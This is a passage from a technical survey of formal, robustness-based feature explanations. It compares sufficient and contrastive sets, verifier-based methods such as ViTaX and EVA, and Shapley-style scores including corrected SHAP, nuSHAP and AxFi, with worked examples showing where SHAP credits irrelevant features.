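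Huang and Marques-Silva extended the definitions to inputs within a distance ε of the original. Their example has three features that can be any real number. The model predicts class 1 if x₁ is strictly between 0 and 2 and 4x₁ is at least x₂ + x₃, and the input is again (1, 1, 1). Over the whole input space, all three features must stay fixed, because the prediction would change if x₁ fell to 0 or if x₂ or x₃ rose to 100. But suppose the changes to the three features can total at most 1. Fixing x₁ is then enough, because x₂ + x₃ can rise only from 2 to 3, which is still below 4x₁ = 4.

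A set that is sufficient in one region is also sufficient in any smaller region inside it. As ε shrinks, the smallest sufficient set can therefore never need more features. Individual features can still become relevant and then irrelevant again, as happens with the lender's applicant:

| Each amount can move by | Contrastive sets | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | None | The empty set |
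| $4,000 | {income, debt} | {income} and {debt} |
| $6,000 | {debt} | {debt} |
| $12,000 | {income} and {debt} | {income, debt} |

Income is relevant at $4,000, irrelevant at $6,000 and relevant again at $12,000. The number of minimal sufficient sets falls from two to one between $4,000 and $6,000, contrary to Huang and Marques-Silva's remark that it never falls as the distance grows. Their weaker formal result does hold: a combination of features that can change the prediction at one distance can also change it at every greater distance.

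The $3,000 row is an example of a special case in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024). The region contains no adversarial example, so there are no contrastive sets, and the prediction stays the same without fixing any feature. No feature is relevant, even though the model uses both income and debt.

Limiting the distance also lets researchers use existing robustness verifiers. Huang and Marques-Silva applied one to neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Each network had 300 processing units, while earlier methods for exact explanations had worked on networks with a few tens of units.

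### Guarding against one chosen class

An ordinary sufficient set protects a prediction against every other class, but some errors matter more than others. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, give the example of a model that correctly recognises a stop sign. The smallest change that causes an error might make the model read the sign as "no passing", but reading it as a 60 km/h speed limit would be far more dangerous. Their method, ViTaX, lets the user choose which class to guard against.

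ViTaX first ranks the features by how strongly the chosen class's score responds to a small change in each. A verifier then checks a set of top-ranked features by letting only those features change, each by up to ε. The set passes if the lowest possible score for the original class is higher than the highest possible score for the chosen class. A binary search finds the largest such set that passes. In an illustration with 16 features, ViTaX tests the top 16, 8, 4, 6 and 5, and returns the top 5.

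The guarantee for the stop sign is that the model will not classify it as a 60 km/h limit even if the selected pixels change by up to ε in any combination. The selected pixels depend on which class the user chooses to guard against. When Wang and colleagues guarded a "straight ahead" sign against "turn right", ViTaX highlighted the side of the arrow's shaft where the head of a right-turn arrow would appear.

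ViTaX lists the features that may change. The remaining features form a sufficient set for excluding the chosen class, meaning that keeping them fixed is enough to rule it out. This set need not be minimal, because the search considers only groups of features taken in order from the top of one ranking.

This difference makes it harder to compare the sizes of explanations from ViTaX and VeriX, an earlier method that finds sufficient sets against all other classes. On images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels, ViTaX returned 121 pixels on average and VeriX returned 472. Wang and colleagues count the smaller number in ViTaX's favour as a more concise explanation. But ViTaX's guarantee requires the other 663 or so pixels to stay fixed, which is more than VeriX requires. It also covers only the chosen class, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may not extend to the others.

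### What the guarantee is worth

The main argument for sufficient sets is that, if the verifier is sound, their guarantee covers every input in the region, including inputs that nobody has thought to test. Fixing the features with the largest SHAP values doesn't guarantee that the prediction will stay the same. In the three-feature model that outputs 1 for an odd number of ones, the output can still change after an auditor fixes any two features.

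The guarantee over the whole input space can also cover ranges of values. Marques-Silva describes "inflated" explanations, which replace single values with ranges. For the lender's applicant, an income of $30,000 and debts of $20,000 together guarantee refusal, but so does any income below $40,000 combined with debts of at least $20,000. The broader statement is easier to apply to other people.

Sufficient sets, unlike SHAP values, also do not require a data distribution. When features have finitely many possible values, Marques-Silva gives an equivalent definition using probability: a set is sufficient if fixing it keeps the prediction the same with probability 1. How common each input is makes no difference, as long as every input in the region has a nonzero probability. Two auditors with different samples of applicants will therefore find the same sufficient sets if they agree on the region,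 though which inputs belong in it is open to dispute.

If an engineer protects the sensors that supply the features in a sufficient set, an attacker can't change the output by altering the other inputs within the region. A contrastive set contains inputs that are enough for an attack to succeed. In the majority vote, an attacker must control two inputs to change the output, and protecting two is enough to prevent this. By the duality, any adequate defence protects at least one feature from every contrastive set.

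A prediction can be wrong even when the guarantee holds. A model that misclassifies a sign can give the same wrong answer throughout the region, and the sufficient set then contains the inputs that keep that answer fixed.

### Large, numerous and unranked sets

Marques-Silva concedes that minimal sufficient sets can be much larger than people can understand. VeriX's explanations average 472 pixels, about 60 percent of the image.

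Part of the trouble can come from the deletion algorithm, which does not always find the smallest set. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a recent default and anyone with both a low income and a high debt. An applicant with all three problems has two minimal sufficient sets, {default} and {income, debt}. If the algorithm tests default first, it drops default because income and debt guarantee the refusal without it, and it ends with {income, debt}. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) calls such a set subset-minimal, because no feature in it is superfluous, and reserves "cardinally minimal" for a set with the fewest features possible.

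*On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) uses the duality to find the smallest set. The method keeps a list of the changes that have altered the prediction so far and proposes the smallest set of features that overlaps with every change on the list. A verifier either accepts the proposal or returns a new change to add to the list.

For this applicant, the method starts by proposing the empty set. The verifier might then find that removing the default and raising the income brings approval. The method could propose income next, and the verifier would find that removing the default and lowering the debt also brings approval. Default is the only feature in both changes, so the method proposes it, and the verifier accepts it. No smaller sufficient set can exist, because every sufficient set must include at least one feature from each change found. The user can also give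 each feature a weight and look for the sufficient set with the lowest total weight.

Another response is to accept a small probability that the prediction will change. The resulting probabilistic explanations can be shorter, but they give up two of the advantages that advocates claim over SHAP, because the guarantee has exceptions and calculating the probability requires a distribution.

The number of sets can be a bigger problem than their size. A majority vote among 21 inputs that are all 1 has 352,716 minimal sufficient sets, each with 11 features. Researchers can use the duality to list such sets, but the list would be too long to read. If a loan applicant receives only one set, whoever chooses the order of the tests decides which true explanation the applicant sees. In the loan example, a lender who tests default first tells the applicant only about income and debt. The applicant could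 improve both and still be refused because of the default.

The lists of relevant and necessary features avoid this problem because they do not depend on the order. For this applicant, all three features are relevant and none is necessary. But this summary does not distinguish default from income, although default alone guarantees refusal and income does so only together with debt. SHAP does distinguish them, giving default 5/24 and the other two features 2/24 each if all eight combinations of the three problems are equally likely. The full collection of sufficient sets also contains enough information to rank default first, and several researchers have built numerical scores from such collections.

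## Scores that turn robustness into a ranking

A list of minimal sufficient sets can show an applicant which facts guarantee a refusal, but not whether income matters more than debt. SHAP gives every feature a number, so users can rank the features. Researchers have also derived scores from robustness in several ways. Some scores measure how far a feature must move before the prediction changes, some count the minimal sufficient sets that contain the feature, and others are Shapley values of a game whose value function describes robustness.

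### The smallest change that alters the prediction

Hsieh and colleagues use a distance. For a set of features S, they look for the smallest change to those features alone that moves the input x out of its present class, y:

$$\epsilon^*_S=\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p\quad\text{such that}\quad f(x+\delta)\neq y\ \text{ and }\ \delta_i=0\ \text{ for every } i\notin S$$

Here δ lists the change to each feature, and ‖δ‖ₚ measures the size of the whole change, for example as the largest change to any one feature. The result is the smallest radius at which changing the features in S can change the prediction, so nobody has to fix a radius in advance.

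The lender from the earlier example refuses anyone whose income is less than twice their debt. An applicant with an income of $30,000 and debts of $20,000 needs to cut the debt by $5,000 or raise the income by $10,000. Debt needs the smaller change, so it ranks first. But this ranking depends on the units. If incomes typically differ between applicants by $20,000 and debts by $5,000, we could use those typical differences as the units. Income then has to move by half a unit and debt by a whole one, so income ranks first.

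Hsieh and colleagues turn the distance into two criteria for judging any set of supposedly important features. Robustness-Sᵣ is the distance when only the important features may change, and should be low. Robustness-S̄ᵣ is the distance when only the other features may change, and should be high. The criteria measure, by degree, whether changing the important features changes the prediction and whether holding them fixed keeps it the same. They can also test SHAP or any other attribution method. An investigator computes both distances for the method's top K features, repeats this for different values of K, and compares the areas under the resulting curves.

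To generate new explanations, a greedy algorithm starts with an empty set of features, calculates what the distance would be after adding each remaining feature, and adds the one that gives the best result. It repeats this step until the set has K features, and the order in which it added them gives a ranking.

A greedy search can stall when features act only in combination. In the earlier example, the lender refuses an applicant for a recent default, or for a low income and a high debt together, and this applicant has all three. Changing any one of them leaves the refusal in place, so no single feature has a finite distance and a search using Robustness-Sᵣ has no basis for choosing which to start with. A search using Robustness-S̄ᵣ picks the default first, because approval is impossible while the default is held fixed. Hsieh and colleagues' algorithms also draw on game theory, and later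 papers call the method Greedy-AS.

Computing the exact distance is intractable for modern neural networks. Hsieh and colleagues estimate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that follows the model's gradients in search of an adversarial example. Any example it finds gives an upper bound on the distance, but PGD may miss a smaller change that also alters the prediction. A verifier could provide a lower bound, but the researchers decided against using one because verifiers were too slow and often gave much looser estimates.

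Hsieh and colleagues report that results on image and text datasets and a user study support their explanations. They also expected the explanations to do well on two established tests. The deletion test removes the top-ranked pixels and measures how far the model's score falls, and the insertion test shows the model only those pixels. They reasoned that a prediction that withstands the worst change should also withstand ordinary removal.

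In *Don't Lie to Me!* (2023), Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues later compared Greedy-AS with eight other methods, including one of their own, on handwritten digits. Greedy-AS had the best Robustness-Sᵣ of the nine but the worst results for both deletion and insertion. One likely reason is that the model's response to a small change in a pixel is a poor guide to its response when the pixel is replaced altogether. Fel and colleagues add that the Robustness-Sᵣ test favours Greedy-AS because it relies on PGD, the same attack that generates the Greedy-AS explanations. Greedy-AS was also slow, taking about 50 hours to produce a hundred explanations of photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection.

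### Certified bounds in place of attacks

Fel and colleagues' own method, EVA, replaces the attack with a verifier that calculates limits on the model's outputs for every input in the perturbation region at once. It works with a fixed radius and measures what they call adversarial overlap, the most by which another class's score could exceed the score of the predicted class, c. The importance of a group of features u is the drop in this overlap when u stays fixed:

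$$\mathrm{EVA}(u)=\overline{AO}(B)-\overline{AO}(B_u),\qquad \overline{AO}(B)=\max_{c'\neq c}\ \overline{f}_{c'}(B)-\underline{f}_{c}(B)$$

B contains all permitted changes, and B_u contains those that leave u unchanged. Bars above and below f mark the verifier's upper and lower limits on a class's score.

Suppose the lender's model uses income as the approval score and twice the debt as the refusal score, both in thousands of dollars. If each amount can move by $6,000, the approval score can be at most 36 and the refusal score at least 28, an overlap of 8. Fixing the debt raises the lowest refusal score to 40 and reduces the overlap by 12, to −4, so debt gets an importance score of 12. Fixing the income reduces the overlap by 6, to 2, so income gets 6.

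At $3,000 no permitted change leads to approval, so neither feature is relevant. EVA still gives debt a score of 6 and income a score of 3, because fixing either one widens the margin of safety. Its scores therefore contain information that sufficient sets leave out, but a high score doesn't mean the feature can change the prediction.

The verifier covers every permitted change, so a negative overlap proves that no adversarial example exists. The ranking has no such guarantee, because each score is the difference between two upper limits, either of which may be too high. Fel and colleagues' results suggest that this imprecision matters in practice. On the handwritten digits, their most precise combination of verification techniques improved the deletion result from 0.148 to 0.089 (lower is better).

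With that combination, EVA came first on deletion, insertion and a third test of fidelity to the model, and second to Greedy-AS on Robustness-Sᵣ. EVA took 1.3 seconds for 500 explanations and Greedy-AS took 335 seconds, both when scoring the cells of a grid laid over the image. For ImageNet the verification was too demanding, so Fel and colleagues estimated the limits at a late layer of the network from random samples and verified only the part after it. This version still did well on the tests, but it lacks the guarantee.

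Greedy-AS and EVA are now mainly of historical interest in the argument about SHAP. Critics continued to object to altered inputs, and *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* points out that even methods designed to make natural-looking changes cannot ensure that the results resemble the model's usual data. The guarantees of later verified methods, including ViTaX, apply to a set of features rather than a ranking. Meanwhile, researchers in logic-based explainability began to calculate scores directly from the minimal sufficient sets.

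### Counting minimal sufficient sets

Formal feature attribution (FFA), which Jinqiang Yu and colleagues proposed, scores a feature by how often it appears in minimal sufficient sets. A weighted version (WFFA) gives more credit for membership of a small set. Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, define the two as follows, where 𝔸 is the collection of all minimal sufficient sets and 𝔸ᵢ contains those that include feature i:

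$$\mathrm{FFA}(i)=\frac{|\mathbb{A}_i|}{|\mathbb{A}|},\qquad \mathrm{WFFA}(i)=\frac{1}{|\mathbb{A}|}\sum_{S\in\mathbb{A}_i}\frac{1}{|S|}$$

Gagan Biradar and colleagues took a more systematic approach in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2024). They borrowed from the study of voting power, where a power index measures a voter's influence over the outcome. A minimal sufficient set resembles a winning coalition that would lose if any one member left. One of their scores, the responsibility index, is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal sufficient set that contains the feature. WFFA has the same form as an older voting measure, the Deegan–Packel index.

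The applicant with three problems has two minimal sufficient sets, {default} and {income, debt}, which give these scores:

| Score | Default | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFA | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| WFFA | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Responsibility index | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

FFA gives all three features the same score because each appears in one of the two sets. WFFA and the responsibility index both rank default first because its set is smaller.

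Biradar and colleagues also stated properties that such scores should have. One is a monotonicity condition. If every minimal sufficient set that contains income also contains default, income must not score higher than default. Another requires only that the scores add up to some specified total, which is weaker than the efficiency axiom of the Shapley value.

Minimal sufficient sets and contrastive sets describe the same facts about a model, but counting how often features appear in them can give different scores. The applicant's contrastive sets are {default, income} and {default, debt}. Default appears in both, so it scores 1, while income and debt each appear in one and score 1/2. FFA gives all three features the same score because it counts appearances in the minimal sufficient sets instead.

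Computing these scores can also require listing a very large number of sets. Huang and colleagues construct a decision tree from k similar blocks that has 2k contrastive sets but 2ᵏ minimal sufficient sets. With 20 blocks, there are 40 contrastive sets and more than a million minimal sufficient sets, and computing FFA would require counting all of the minimal sufficient sets.

### Shapley values of a robustness game

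Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, kept the Shapley value and replaced SHAP's value function. They had examples in which SHAP assigns importance to features that cannot change the prediction, and they attributed the fault solely to the use of expected outputs. Their corrected SHAP score uses a game in which a coalition is worth 1 or 0:

$$v_a(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } S \text{ is a sufficient set}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

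Averaging over orders of arrival is simple in this game. In each order, features are fixed at their actual values one at a time, and the one feature whose arrival makes the fixed set sufficient gets all the credit. A feature's score is the share of all orders in which it does this. Shapley and Martin Shubik measured voting power the same way in 1954, crediting the voter who turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

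For the applicant with three problems, default secures the refusal when it comes first or second, which happens in four of the six orders. Income secures it only in the order debt, income, default, and debt only in the order income, debt, default. The scores are therefore 2/3 for default and 1/6 each for income and debt.

Unlike FFA, corrected SHAP scores don't depend on which collection of sets is counted. Létoffé and colleagues prove that the scores are identical in a second game, where a coalition is worth 1 if changing its features can change the prediction. Suppose features are fixed one at a time, and the fixed set first becomes sufficient when a particular feature is added. If the features are instead freed in the reverse order, a change in the prediction first becomes possible when that same feature is freed. Every order has exactly one reverse, so averaging over all orders gives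 each feature the same score in both games.

The scores are never negative, and they add up to 1 unless the prediction is already secure with no feature fixed, in which case they are all 0. They also do not depend on the numbers that code the classes. A model gets the same scores whether it codes "refuse" and "approve" as 0 and 1 or as 0 and 100. The scores also work for classes such as "cat" and "dog", for which an average has no obvious meaning.

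In the same paper, Létoffé and colleagues try a compromise that stays closer to SHAP. They replace the model with a function that returns 1 if the prediction matches the one for the original input and 0 otherwise, then run the ordinary SHAP tool on that function. The value of a coalition becomes the probability that the prediction stays the same, so this version, sSHAP, still averages. They tested it on six small decision trees that earlier work had used to demonstrate SHAP's faults. SHAP scored some irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of 112 cases, and sSHAP never did. But the trees are a selected group, and Létoffé and colleagues acknowledge that sSHAP can produce the same fault when a model's only outputs are 0 and 1.

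### How nuSHAP estimates the corrected scores

Exact calculation of corrected SHAP scores is feasible only for limited kinds of model, so in practice researchers estimate them. *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (2025), by Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, introduced a tool for this called nuSHAP. It uses a sampling algorithm that Castro, Gómez and Tejada published in 2009:

1. Draw an order of the features at random.
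2. Go through the order and find each feature's marginal contribution to the features before it.
3. Repeat for a set number of orders and average each feature's contributions.

The user chooses a margin of error and an acceptable chance of exceeding it, and these determine how many orders the algorithm draws. In their experiments, Marques-Silva and colleagues asked for an error of at most 0.0015 with at least 98.5% probability.

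Their worked example is a model with four features and one minimal sufficient set, {1, 2}. If the features are added in the random order 3, 1, 4, 2, the set becomes sufficient only when feature 2 is added, so feature 2 gets a contribution of 1 and the others get 0. Over many orders, the average contributions of features 1 and 2 approach 1/2 each. Those of features 3 and 4 stay at exactly 0, because adding an irrelevant feature never makes an insufficient set sufficient. The estimate for a relevant feature can also be 0 if that feature doesn't complete a sufficient set in any of the sampled orders.

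The algorithm must check many sets for sufficiency, and a verifier would usually be too slow. nuSHAP therefore offers a test that needs only a table of inputs with known predictions. A set counts as sufficient if every row that matches the original input on the set's features has the same prediction as that input. To check this, the program takes the rows with a different prediction and removes those that differ from the original input on any feature in the set. If any row is left, the set is not sufficient.

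In the four-feature example, 12 of the 16 possible inputs have a different prediction from the original. To test {1, 3, 4}, the program crosses out the eight of these rows that differ from the original on feature 1, two more that differ on feature 3, and another that differs on feature 4. The remaining row differs only on feature 2, so {1, 3, 4} fails. The running time grows in proportion to the number of rows times the number of features.

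The test is exact with a table of every possible input, but with a sample, a set can appear sufficient simply because the sample contains no counterexample. For instance, if nobody else in a file of real loan applications earns exactly $30,000, income alone would look sufficient for this applicant. Marques-Silva and colleagues allow the user to treat nearby values as equal, which reduces the problem but adds another choice. They describe sample-based explanations as accurate to the data but not to the model.

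In the more recent overview, Létoffé and colleagues recommend a true sufficiency test for models where that test is fast, and the table for complex models. On handwritten digits, nuSHAP averaged 49 seconds with a table and the SHAP tool averaged 281 seconds, though SHAP was faster on several small datasets. The two tools often ranked inputs very differently.

### Credit for the adversarial examples a feature excludes

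In the 0/1 game, all insufficient sets are worth nothing. But one insufficient set may rule out nearly every adversarial example while another rules out hardly any. Huang and colleagues designed their score, AxFi (adversarial examples-based feature importance), to take account of this difference. They look only at adversarial examples in which every changed feature was necessary for the change, which means that the changed features form a contrastive set. If Y₁ to Yₙ are the contrastive sets and wⱼ is the number of adversarial examples that change exactly the features in Yⱼ, the value function is:

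$$v_r(S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j:\,S\cap Y_j\neq\varnothing} w_j$$

Fixing a feature blocks every adversarial example that would have to change it. A coalition's value is therefore the number of adversarial examples that it blocks, divided by n, the number of contrastive sets. The Shapley value of this game has a short formula:

$$\mathrm{AxFi}(i)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j:\,i\in Y_j}\frac{w_j}{|Y_j|}$$

Each adversarial example counts for one unit, which the formula splits equally among the features that it changes.

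Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a model of three features. The first and third can be 0, 1 or 2, and the second can be 0 or 1. The model puts the input (2, 1, 2) in class 1. Changing one feature never alters the class, but changing any two can. The contrastive sets are {1, 2} (one adversarial example), {1, 3} (four) and {2, 3} (two).

Fixing feature 1 blocks five of the seven adversarial examples, fixing feature 2 blocks three, and fixing feature 3 blocks six. Fixing any two features blocks all seven. The formula gives (1/2 + 4/2)/3 = 5/6 for feature 1, (1/2 + 2/2)/3 = 1/2 for feature 2, and (4/2 + 2/2)/3 = 1 for feature 3. In the 0/1 game, each feature gets 1/3 because the three are interchangeable: any two are sufficient, and none is sufficient alone. The last row of the table shows the ordinary SHAP values of the model's output, assuming all 18 possible inputs are equally likely.

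| Shapley value of | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 0/1 game (corrected SHAP) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The AxFi game | 5/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| The average-output game (SHAP) | 7/36 | 5/36 | 10/36 |

AxFi and SHAP agree on the ranking here. This is not very surprising, since AxFi gives a feature a higher score the more bad cases it prevents, and bad cases also lower SHAP's averages. AxFi still scores only relevant features, and every relevant feature gets a positive score. But its scores again depend partly on how common an outcome is, a dependence that the 0/1 game had removed.

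Counting also makes the scores depend on how the features are coded. The model in this example treats the values 0 and 1 of feature 3 the same. If we merge them, the model's behaviour doesn't change, but the numbers of adversarial examples fall from 1, 4 and 2 to 1, 2 and 1. Features 1 and 3 now tie at 1/2, while feature 2 gets 1/3. Corrected SHAP scores stay at 1/3 each. In their program, Huang and colleagues replace the counts with the proportion of adversarial examples among the possible changes, which they estimate from 5,000 samples when exact counting is too hard. This makes continuous features manageable, but the proportion depends on how one samples the changes.

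AxFi can also rank a necessary feature below one that is not necessary. Huang and colleagues describe a case with contrastive sets {1} and {2, 3}, where the first has one adversarial example and the second has five. The minimal sufficient sets are {1, 2} and {1, 3}, so feature 1 belongs to both. AxFi gives feature 1 a score of 1/2 and feature 2 a score of 5/4, which violates Biradar and colleagues' monotonicity condition. The 0/1 game gives feature 1 a score of 2/3 and the others 1/6 each. AxFi's order makes sense for someone who wants to block as many adversarial examples as possible by fixing one feature, but someone who needs a guarantee that none remain has to fix feature 1.

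Huang and colleagues define a second form of AxFi with the Banzhaf index, another measure of voting power, which gives every coalition equal weight instead of averaging over orders. The choice between the two rules made little difference in their experiments. They compared the top five features for 50 cases from each of ten datasets, using an overlap score that is about 0.97 for identical lists. The two forms of AxFi had an average score of at least 0.83 on every dataset. AxFi and WFFA agreed less, although both start from robustness, with average scores ranging from 0.08 on a wine dataset to 0.79 on a software-defect dataset. On two of the ten datasets, AxFi's top features were on average closer to SHAP's than to WFFA's when the comparison ignored the signs of the SHAP values.

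### The Shapley rule under different value functions

The Shapley rule is therefore compatible with robustness. The uniqueness theorem applies to the 0/1 game and to AxFi's game just as it does to SHAP's, so the dispute over whether SHAP or a robustness-based score better measures importance is about the value function and cannot be settled by appealing to the axioms.

The 0/1 game values a coalition by what it can guarantee, whereas SHAP uses an average. In this respect, the 0/1 game is closer to Shapley's own account.

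Changing the value function also loses some of SHAP's practical advantages. The scores no longer add up to the gap between a prediction and the average, and they have no sign to show the direction of a feature's effect. Additivity still holds for games, but an engineer can no longer add up a feature's scores over the trees of a large model, because guaranteeing each tree's output separately may require fixing more features than guaranteeing the output of the whole model.

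## Whether an input that cannot change the prediction must score zero

The corrected SHAP score is zero if and only if a feature is irrelevant, meaning that it belongs to no minimal sufficient set. The score's proposers think every importance score should meet this condition. SHAP can give an irrelevant feature a nonzero score and a relevant feature a score of zero, because it averages over altered inputs instead of checking whether any of them changes the prediction. Létoffé and colleagues call SHAP values misleading for this reason. A defender can answer that SHAP explains something other than what could change a prediction.

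### A linear model that reverses the ranking

The two notions can disagree completely even about a simple model. Suppose a classifier computes the score 4a + b + 2c − 0.5 from three independent features, a, b and c. It predicts "yes" if the score is positive and "no" otherwise. Each feature averages 0, and the input to explain is (0, 3, 1), which scores 4.5.

Because the averages are all 0, each SHAP value is the feature's weight times its actual value. The last column of the table shows how far each feature would have to fall, with the other two fixed, to bring the score to zero.

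| Feature | Weight | Actual value | SHAP value | Fall needed to reach the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.125 |
| b | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |
| c | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.25 |

SHAP ranks b first and a last, while a ranking by the smallest change puts a first and b last. Because a is at its average, it accounts for none of the gap of 5 between this score and the average score of −0.5. But a has the largest weight, so a small change in it moves the score the most.

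Suppose each feature can move by up to 1 in either direction. The score can then fall by 4 through a, by 1 through b and by 2 through c. Fixing a limits the fall to 3, which keeps the prediction at "yes", so a alone is a sufficient set even though its SHAP value is zero. Fixing b and c together limits the fall to 4, and the prediction still stays "yes". The corrected SHAP scores are 2/3 for a and 1/6 each for b and c.

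If each feature can move by up to 1.25, *a* alone can lower the score by 5 and change the prediction, whereas *b* and *c* together can lower it by only 3.75, so *a* is the only relevant feature. SHAP still scores *a* at zero and divides the whole gap between the two irrelevant features.

Few people would call these SHAP values wrong, since a feature at its average contributes nothing to a departure from the average. The critics' examples show the same pattern in less familiar models, and over the whole input space instead of a limited region. If the changes here had no limit, any of the three features could change the prediction alone. All three would then be relevant, and only feature a's SHAP value of zero would break the critics' condition.

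### Two contributions that cancel out

Létoffé and colleagues use a regression model with two features, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. The output is 1 whenever x₁ is 1. When x₁ is 0, the output is −1/2 if x₂ is 0 and 3/2 if x₂ is 1. The input to explain is (1, 1), where the output is 1.

As long as x₁ stays at 1, changing x₂ has no effect. Changing x₁ alone raises the output to 3/2. The only minimal sufficient set is therefore {x₁}, and x₂ is irrelevant.

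We compute the SHAP values assuming that all four inputs are equally likely. The average output is 3/4. It is 1 if we know only that x₁ is 1, and 5/4 if we know only that x₂ is 1.

| Order | x₁ adds | x₂ adds |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 1 − 3/4 = 1/4 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| x₂, then x₁ | 1 − 5/4 = −1/4 | 5/4 − 3/4 = 1/2 |
| Average | 0 | 1/4 |

Each order counts for half, so x₁ receives +1/8 from one and −1/8 from the other, and its SHAP value is zero. The irrelevant feature x₂ gets the entire gap of 1/4 between the output and the average. The corrected SHAP scores are instead 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

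The cancellation depends on how often x₂ is 1. If x₁ is 1 in a share p of cases and x₂ is 1 in a share q, and the two are independent, the SHAP values are:

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-p)(1-2q),\qquad \phi_2=(1-p)(1-q)$$

The value for x₁ is zero only if q is exactly one half or x₁ never varies, while the value for x₂ is positive whenever both features vary. Suppose x₁ is 1 in half of all cases and x₂ is 1 in 90 percent of them. SHAP then gives x₁ −0.2 and x₂ 0.05, so the relevant feature's value is larger in magnitude, but the irrelevant one still gets some credit. The complaint that SHAP credits irrelevant features is therefore stronger than the complaint that it gives relevant ones nothing, since a zero for a varying relevant feature requires its contributions to cancel exactly, which would be a coincidence.

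### From Boolean classifiers to smooth regression

One objection is that the critics built such models to make SHAP look bad, and *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* openly describes how they did it. They chose a model in which the features that fix the prediction are obvious, then set the outputs elsewhere in the input space to produce the SHAP values they wanted. In their four-feature decision tree, features 1 and 2 form the only minimal sufficient set, yet both have a SHAP value of zero, while the irrelevant features 3 and 4 have values of −0.042 and −0.208.

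The critics have since extended the examples to answer one objection after another. As Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, describe the history, Huang and Marques-Silva's examples from 2023 were all classifiers, and a sceptic could suspect that few such cases existed. The 2024 paper answers with proofs about Boolean classifiers, in which every feature and the output are 0 or 1. It proves that examples exist for the following numbers of features, again assuming that all inputs are equally likely:

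| What happens | Number of features |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero SHAP value | Any number from 3 up |
| A relevant feature has a SHAP value of zero | Any odd number from 3 up |
| Both happen in the same case | Any even number from 4 up |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest SHAP value, ignoring signs | Any number from 4 up |

The first problem in the table can arise with ordinary rules. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a guarantor or has no recent default. One successful applicant has a guarantor and a recent default. The guarantor alone secures the approval, so the default is irrelevant. If half of all applicants have a guarantor, half have a recent default, and the two are independent, the guarantor gets a SHAP score of 3/8 and the default gets −1/8.

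Another objection was that the examples treated classes as numbers. One classifier in the critics' 2026 overview has the classes 0, 1, 4 and 7, and its SHAP values are 0 for the only relevant feature and 1/12 and −1/2 for the two irrelevant ones. If 4 and 7 are only labels, their average is meaningless, and a practitioner would normally explain the probability of a class instead. The objection is weaker for Boolean outputs, because the average of a 0/1 output is the probability of getting a 1. It doesn't apply to regression, because the outputs are real quantities.

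The two-feature regression model above is the α = 1/4 case of a family of models that output 1 − 6α or 1 + 2α when x₁ is 0, and 1 otherwise. For any nonzero α, x₁ has a SHAP value of 0, while x₂, the irrelevant feature, has a SHAP value of α. Increasing α therefore raises the irrelevant feature's SHAP value without limit.

These models have only a few possible outputs, which could also look artificial, so Létoffé and colleagues let both features take any value from −1/2 to 3/2. The output is x₁ if x₁ is at least 1/2. If x₁ is below 1/2, the output is x₂ − 2 when x₂ is below 1/2 and x₂ + 1 when x₂ is at least 1/2. At the input (1, 1), x₁ is again the only relevant feature if even small differences in output count as changes. The SHAP values are 0 for x₁ and 1/2 for x₂.

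That model's output jumps when x₁ crosses 1/2, whereas many models in use are continuous. The next example is Lipschitz continuous, which means that there is a constant C such that the output never changes by more than C times the distance between two inputs. Researchers use limits of this kind to make models more robust to adversarial examples. Both features now range from 0 to 2, the input is (1, 1), and for positive α we can write the function as:

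$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+\alpha\,(x_1-1)\,g(x_1,x_2)$$

$$g(x_1,x_2)=\begin{cases}0 & x_1\le 1,\ x_2\le 1\\ 4 & x_1\ge 1,\ x_2\le 1\\ 28(x_2-1) & x_1\le 1,\ x_2\ge 1\\ 4(2-x_2) & x_1\ge 1,\ x_2\ge 1\end{cases}$$

When x₁ is 1, the second term is zero and the output is 1 whatever x₂ is. The numbers 4 and 28 make the averages match those of the earlier family: 1 − α with neither feature known, 1 with x₁ known, and 1 + α with x₂ known. The SHAP values are therefore again 0 for x₁ and α for x₂.

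Lipschitz continuity is a limited safeguard because C can be large. With α = 1/4, the output is −7 at (0, 2), compared with 1 at the input being explained, and near that corner the output changes eight times as fast as x₁. The low outputs there pull down the overall average but don't affect the average with x₂ known, so learning x₂ appears to raise the expected output a lot. The example shows that the problem can arise without jumps in the output, but not that it arises in models whose outputs change slowly.

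The last objection concerned the remaining kinks in the function, where its slope changes abruptly. Létoffé and colleagues argue that replacing narrow strips around the kinks with polynomials that preserve the averages can make the model as smooth as one likes. They outline this construction but do not write out a finished model.

After these steps, a defender can't blame the examples on class labels, a small number of possible outputs or discontinuity. But proofs that examples exist, even in unlimited numbers, do not show how often models trained on real data behave this way. The critics' count on six decision trees does not show how common the fault is either, because earlier work had already used those trees to demonstrate it.

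### What a SHAP value of zero means

Létoffé and colleagues define "misleading" as failing to respect relevance, and their examples prove that SHAP values can be misleading in this sense. Whether the values mislead anyone in the ordinary sense depends on what people take them to mean. The critics' evidence consists of models and calculations and includes no tests on users.

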